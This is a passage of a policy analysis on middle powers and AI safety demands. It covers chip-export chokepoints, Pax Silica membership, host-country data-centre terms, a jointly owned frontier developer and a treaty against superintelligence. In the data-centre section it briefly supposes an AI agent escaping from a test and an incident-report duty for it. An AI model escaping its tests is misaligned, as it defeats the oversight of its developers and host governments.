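| Taiwan | TSMC's manufacture of the most advanced chips | over 90% in the early 2020s | months |
| South Korea | high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | roughly 80% in 2025 | months |
| Japan | silicon wafers, the discs that chips are made on | about half | slower, since chipmakers hold stocks |

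The wafer figure covers two companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, and comes from the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. Taiwan's share has probably fallen a little since TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona.

In principle, South Korea could license memory exports only for chips going to developers that had accepted outside tests. But SK Hynix sells memory to Nvidia, Nvidia sells finished chips to a cloud company, and the cloud company rents them to a developer, so each company would have to impose the condition on the next. A general restriction on memory exports would be simpler to enforce, but it would raise the price of computing for every developer, including those that had accepted the tests.

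Either kind of restriction would be expensive for the country imposing it. Semiconductors made up about a quarter of South Korea's goods exports in 2025. ASML, the Netherlands' most valuable company, had sales of about €33 billion that year. Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter an attack by China, so it is probably the least likely of the four to threaten the United States.

Customers also look for other suppliers when exports are restricted. In 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korea's factories kept running, its government paid for domestic production, and some Japanese suppliers lost business before Japan lifted the controls in 2023. ASML's machines would take much longer to copy than these chemicals.

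The main objection is that the United States can do more damage in return. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Washington could attach conditions to sales of advanced chips, tighten cloud contracts or use its security relationships to discourage countries from taking part. American export rules already cover some foreign equipment made with American technology. ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so Washington could also halt production of those machines.

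Supporters of using chokepoints disagree about how openly to do it. Brookings advises against using them to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation, but considers mutual dependence a reason for restraint on all sides. Anton Leicht argues that if middle powers tried to build their own frontier model, they would have to threaten to slow or divert supplies so that Washington would let them buy the chips they needed.

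For a safety demand, the cautious approach looks better. In the four-state example, each member of the coalition lost 15 to retaliation and gained only 10 from the test. If fear of counter-restrictions halved the chance that Washington would retaliate, the expected loss would fall to 7.5, and a state whose membership was decisive would join. For this to work, Washington would have to believe that South Korea might cut off memory chip supplies, even if it never did.

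### Pax Silica puts the suppliers in an American group

That belief is hard to create when the suppliers are already cooperating with Washington. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other AI inputs, and to reduce reliance on China.

| Date | Joined |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States |
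| 17 December 2025 | the Netherlands, as a partner that did not sign the declaration |
| January and February 2026 | Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India |
| March to May 2026 | Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway |
| Late June 2026 | the EU, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Kazakhstan and six Latin American countries |
| 31 July 2026 | Italy |

Taiwan has taken part without signing, and Canada is an observer. So all four places that hold the main chokepoints are in the group or close to it.

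The EU joined Pax Silica late because its members could not agree. On 27 March 2026 their representatives failed to authorise the European Commission to negotiate with Washington, and Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* reported that France would have voted against. France denied that it stood alone, saying that seven other countries also wanted clarification and were challenging the American refusal to negotiate, according to Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026). France had been the loudest sceptic, and The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that it presented the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe.

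Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’—no new date for green light from EU27* reported that the Commission and Washington had hoped to formalise the arrangement in mid-May. The Commission first had to give member states guarantees about how the initiative would run and their role in it. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* lists France among the states that asked for guarantees. Member states' ambassadors approved EU membership on 3 June, and the Commission signed later that month.

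France's resistance therefore won member states more control over the Commission, but there is no sign that it changed the American terms. The Commission wanted governments to sign as a bloc, but Sweden joined by itself, and Finland did the same shortly afterwards, while France was holding out. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a common chip policy weakens its bargaining power, and that a fragmented Europe suits American strategy.

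Membership may also make it harder to demand safety commitments. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries signed a related American statement in June that commits them to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. A signatory that later fined an American developer for refusing a test could expect Washington to cite the statement in objecting.

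A draft State Department letter went further. It described signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment that countries could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to a Reuters report of 14 August cited by Brookings. The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had also joined. But the draft did not name China, so its wording could also cover a middle-power coalition with its own testing rules. It is unclear whether the State Department sent the letter.

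Pax Silica members have so far been able to sign safety texts too. Japan and Britain both signed the Paris Declaration and, days later, on 15 November, joined the United States and seven other countries in a Pax Silica declaration on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the Pax Silica declaration creates no treaty obligations. The Paris Declaration doesn't either, so the two are easy to reconcile. A joint safety rule with penalties would be harder to reconcile with Pax Silica.

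Membership in Pax Silica also did not protect members' access to frontier models. Japan, South Korea and Britain had belonged for six months when the June order cut them off from Anthropic's newest models, and the EU signed while that order was still in force. Either their place in the supply chain did not sway Washington, or their governments never tried to use it as leverage.

### Data centres in return for access

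Leicht would prefer middle powers to make themselves useful to American developers. A country would build data centres quickly and let the developers run their models there. In return, any model on sale in the United States would also be on sale in the host country. Leicht favours making these deals with companies because an unrelated dispute could wreck an agreement with Washington. Companies with large investments abroad would have a reason to lobby against cutting off their host countries' access.

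These deals would form part of a wider framework for importing AI. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* proposes long-term agreements between governments and major developers that would cover AI for the government's own use and set terms for private companies' contracts. It distinguishes three risks for importers.

| Risk | Protection |
|---|---|
| The developer raises prices or supplies a weaker version | software and contracts that let customers switch between models |
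| The developer diverts scarce computing to other uses | suppliers in several countries, and some data centres at home |
| The developer or its government cuts off access | secure domestic computing for defence, and a less advanced allied developer, such as Mistral AI, as a fallback |

Leicht's terms do not include outside tests or incident reporting, but a government could add them. Norway, for example, could require developers to give its evaluators each new model four weeks before running it for customers in a Norwegian data centre. It would need to word this requirement carefully to avoid conflict with the promise of equal access. If the evaluators received the model only on the day of its American release, Norwegians would get it four weeks after Americans.

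Unlike a customer, a host government has some leverage over models that a developer uses only internally. If the developer trains or runs such a model in a Norwegian data centre, Norwegian law applies to the building and the people who operate it. Norway could require a report if an AI agent escaped from a test there, whether or not the model was on sale. This leverage covers only the activities that a developer chooses to move abroad, and the developer would probably keep its most sensitive research at home.

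A developer might avoid such terms by building elsewhere. Suppose a site in Norway is worth 25 to a developer and a site in the Gulf is worth 20. If only Norway sets safety terms, they can cost the developer no more than 5. If the Gulf host sets the same terms, they can cost up to 25. Host countries therefore gain more by agreeing on minimum terms than by competing to be the easiest place to build. Norway and the United Arab Emirates, which both signed the September call, could start with the terms that cost a developer least, such as prompt notice of incidents in their own data centres. A right to delay a model's release would be much more likely to drive investment away.

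A developer can choose another country before it builds a data centre but cannot move the building afterwards, so the host can then ask for more. Developers know this and will want contracts that protect them from new rules. A government should therefore put safety terms in the original contract, with a date for reviewing them as models improve.

The strongest objection to relying on data centres is that the United States can still withdraw the model. Under the June order, a Norwegian data centre could have kept running Anthropic's older models but not Fable 5. Leicht replies that developers would fight to protect their foreign investments. They probably would, but Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, so lobbying might shorten a cut-off but not prevent it.

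A country with cheap electricity can also make one of these deals alone. Like the side deal in the four-state example, the deal gives the host something to lose if it joins a demand that the developer dislikes. Leicht favours joint negotiations, which would reduce this problem if the countries stayed together once developers began making separate offers.

### A frontier developer that several countries own

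Middle powers would depend less on foreign developers if they had a good model of their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that they could build one together. Training a frontier model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries can share a cost that would be too high for any one of them. An article on the OECD's AI site, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies.

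The blueprint includes these projections for the most expensive single training run and the most expensive single computing cluster in each year:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

These seemingly affordable amounts cover individual projects, not a year's spending. A leading developer may carry out several in a year, and the training figures leave out staff. Abecassis and colleagues also acknowledge higher forecasts, including one by Anthropic's chief executive that a single training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

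Leicht estimates that a whole programme would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus another $100 billion for every six months of delay. It would need roughly three million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The blueprint counted computing power equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips in the G7 countries outside the United States in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States.

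Governments have offered far less than that. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money, and it hopes private investors will add €20 billion or more. Brookings reports that five American companies were expected to spend over $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, suggest starting with a small group of countries. Sweden could supply low-carbon electricity and researchers, while others supplied chips or data. Newer methods allow data centres in different countries to work on the same training run, which would help Europe pool its computing capacity. But nobody has demonstrated the most promising of these methods on the largest models, and Europe has about a tenth as much computing capacity as the United States.

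Like a good free model, the shared model would reduce what a country lost by banning an American product, which would make the threat of a ban more believable. It could do this without being the best in the world, but in the four-state example it would have to do more than 80% of the American product's work. An inferior model might reach that level for office work long before it did for defending a bank against hackers.

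The greatest practical obstacle is again the United States. The partnership would need American chips, and Leicht points out that its engineers would also want American AI tools to write code. Washington could withhold both, and would have a reason to, because a government that considered Fable 5 too dangerous for foreigners would be unlikely to want a European equivalent outside its control. Leicht thinks the project will probably not happen, although it is the only full protection against losing access.

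Supporters can reply that even a partial success would be useful. Abecassis and colleagues expect that the partnership would attract researchers, improve data and strengthen governments' technical skills whether or not it reached the frontier. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers came from, or were working in, countries other than the United States and China. Leicht warns in *Import Imperatives* that such a project "fails extraordinarily slowly", and worries that a government could keep funding a weak domestic developer and put off securing access to better models.

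A shared developer would not necessarily be safe, because it would be another company or agency trying to reach the frontier, with governments impatient for results. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that a partnership is not "safety-leaning by default", but they argue that owners, unlike buyers, get to decide how a developer trains a model. Members could also require their own developer to pass the same test they wanted OpenAI to pass, which would make it harder to call the test impractical or biased against American companies.

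### A narrower project for industry

Brookings proposes a smaller effort in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids. They have strong companies and useful data in these areas, and buyers there may care more about security than price. The first project could build on Noetra, a Japanese initiative with 44 investors that is developing models for robots. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would still depend on the United States for computing. Brookings thinks a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars, though the most plausible European and national funds amount to tens of billions.

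Public purchasing could make up part of the difference. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building work. Brookings proposes that governments promise a share of their purchases in certain fields and open their tenders to suppliers from the other members, to create customers for new products. The same tenders could require outside testing from every bidder, including American ones. Applying that condition to 1% of EU public purchasing would cover about €20 billion a year.

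The proposal also deals with free riding better than most. Countries would have access to shared computing, models and contracts only while they contributed. They could still work with American or Chinese firms, but could not accept arrangements that undermined the group's security. In terms of the four-state example, this combines a members-only benefit with a limit on side deals. The proposal's weakness is its slow timeline, since Noetra does not plan to have its main robotics model until around 2030.

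### A treaty against superintelligence

Staff at Conjecture, an AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, want middle powers to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They reject what they call the "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will respect its sovereignty after winning the race. They argue that even a loyal ally would have little control over whether the winner's AI was safe. The same criticism could be made of the data-centre deals Leicht proposes.

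Under the proposed treaty, members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with countries outside it. They would also define levels of dangerous AI research in advance and agree on a joint response to each. The pressure would be mainly economic and would increase as a country's research reached higher levels. Acting together would make the response predictable and spread any retaliation among the members. A country could escape the pressure by joining and accepting inspections, and the hope is that even the superpowers would eventually do so.

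The treaty would take effect only when its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The 24 countries that signed the September call or the Paris Declaration have roughly a quarter of the world's output but about 9% of its population. India's membership would be enough to pass the population threshold. Without India, the coalition would need several other populous countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

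Leicht objects that each member would gain by defecting. A country that left could buy American AI again while the others went without it, attract businesses from those countries, and perhaps get a reward from Washington. It would also keep most of whatever protection the others achieved by continuing to try to prevent superintelligence.

The proposal relies on the threshold and on trade restrictions that would hurt outsiders more as membership grew, as similar restrictions did under the Montreal Protocol. The threshold solves the problem of going first but does much less to keep members in afterwards. When members account for only 20% of world output, most trade would still be with non-members, so leaving could easily look more attractive than staying.

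Under the treaty, members would also give up a great deal at the start. Restricting American AI services would deprive them of much of what they would lose from a ban, and they would do it to stop research that the United States may consider vital to its security. A government that believed superintelligence was likely to kill its citizens might accept that loss. Few governments have acted as if they believe this, and the ones that signed in Paris would not commit to a testing date.

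The paper acknowledges that delay would weaken the treaty. A superpower confident that superintelligence was close and would give it a lasting advantage might accept severe economic losses to get there first. Middle powers would therefore have to agree while many of their voters still saw the danger as distant, when the sacrifice would be hardest to justify.
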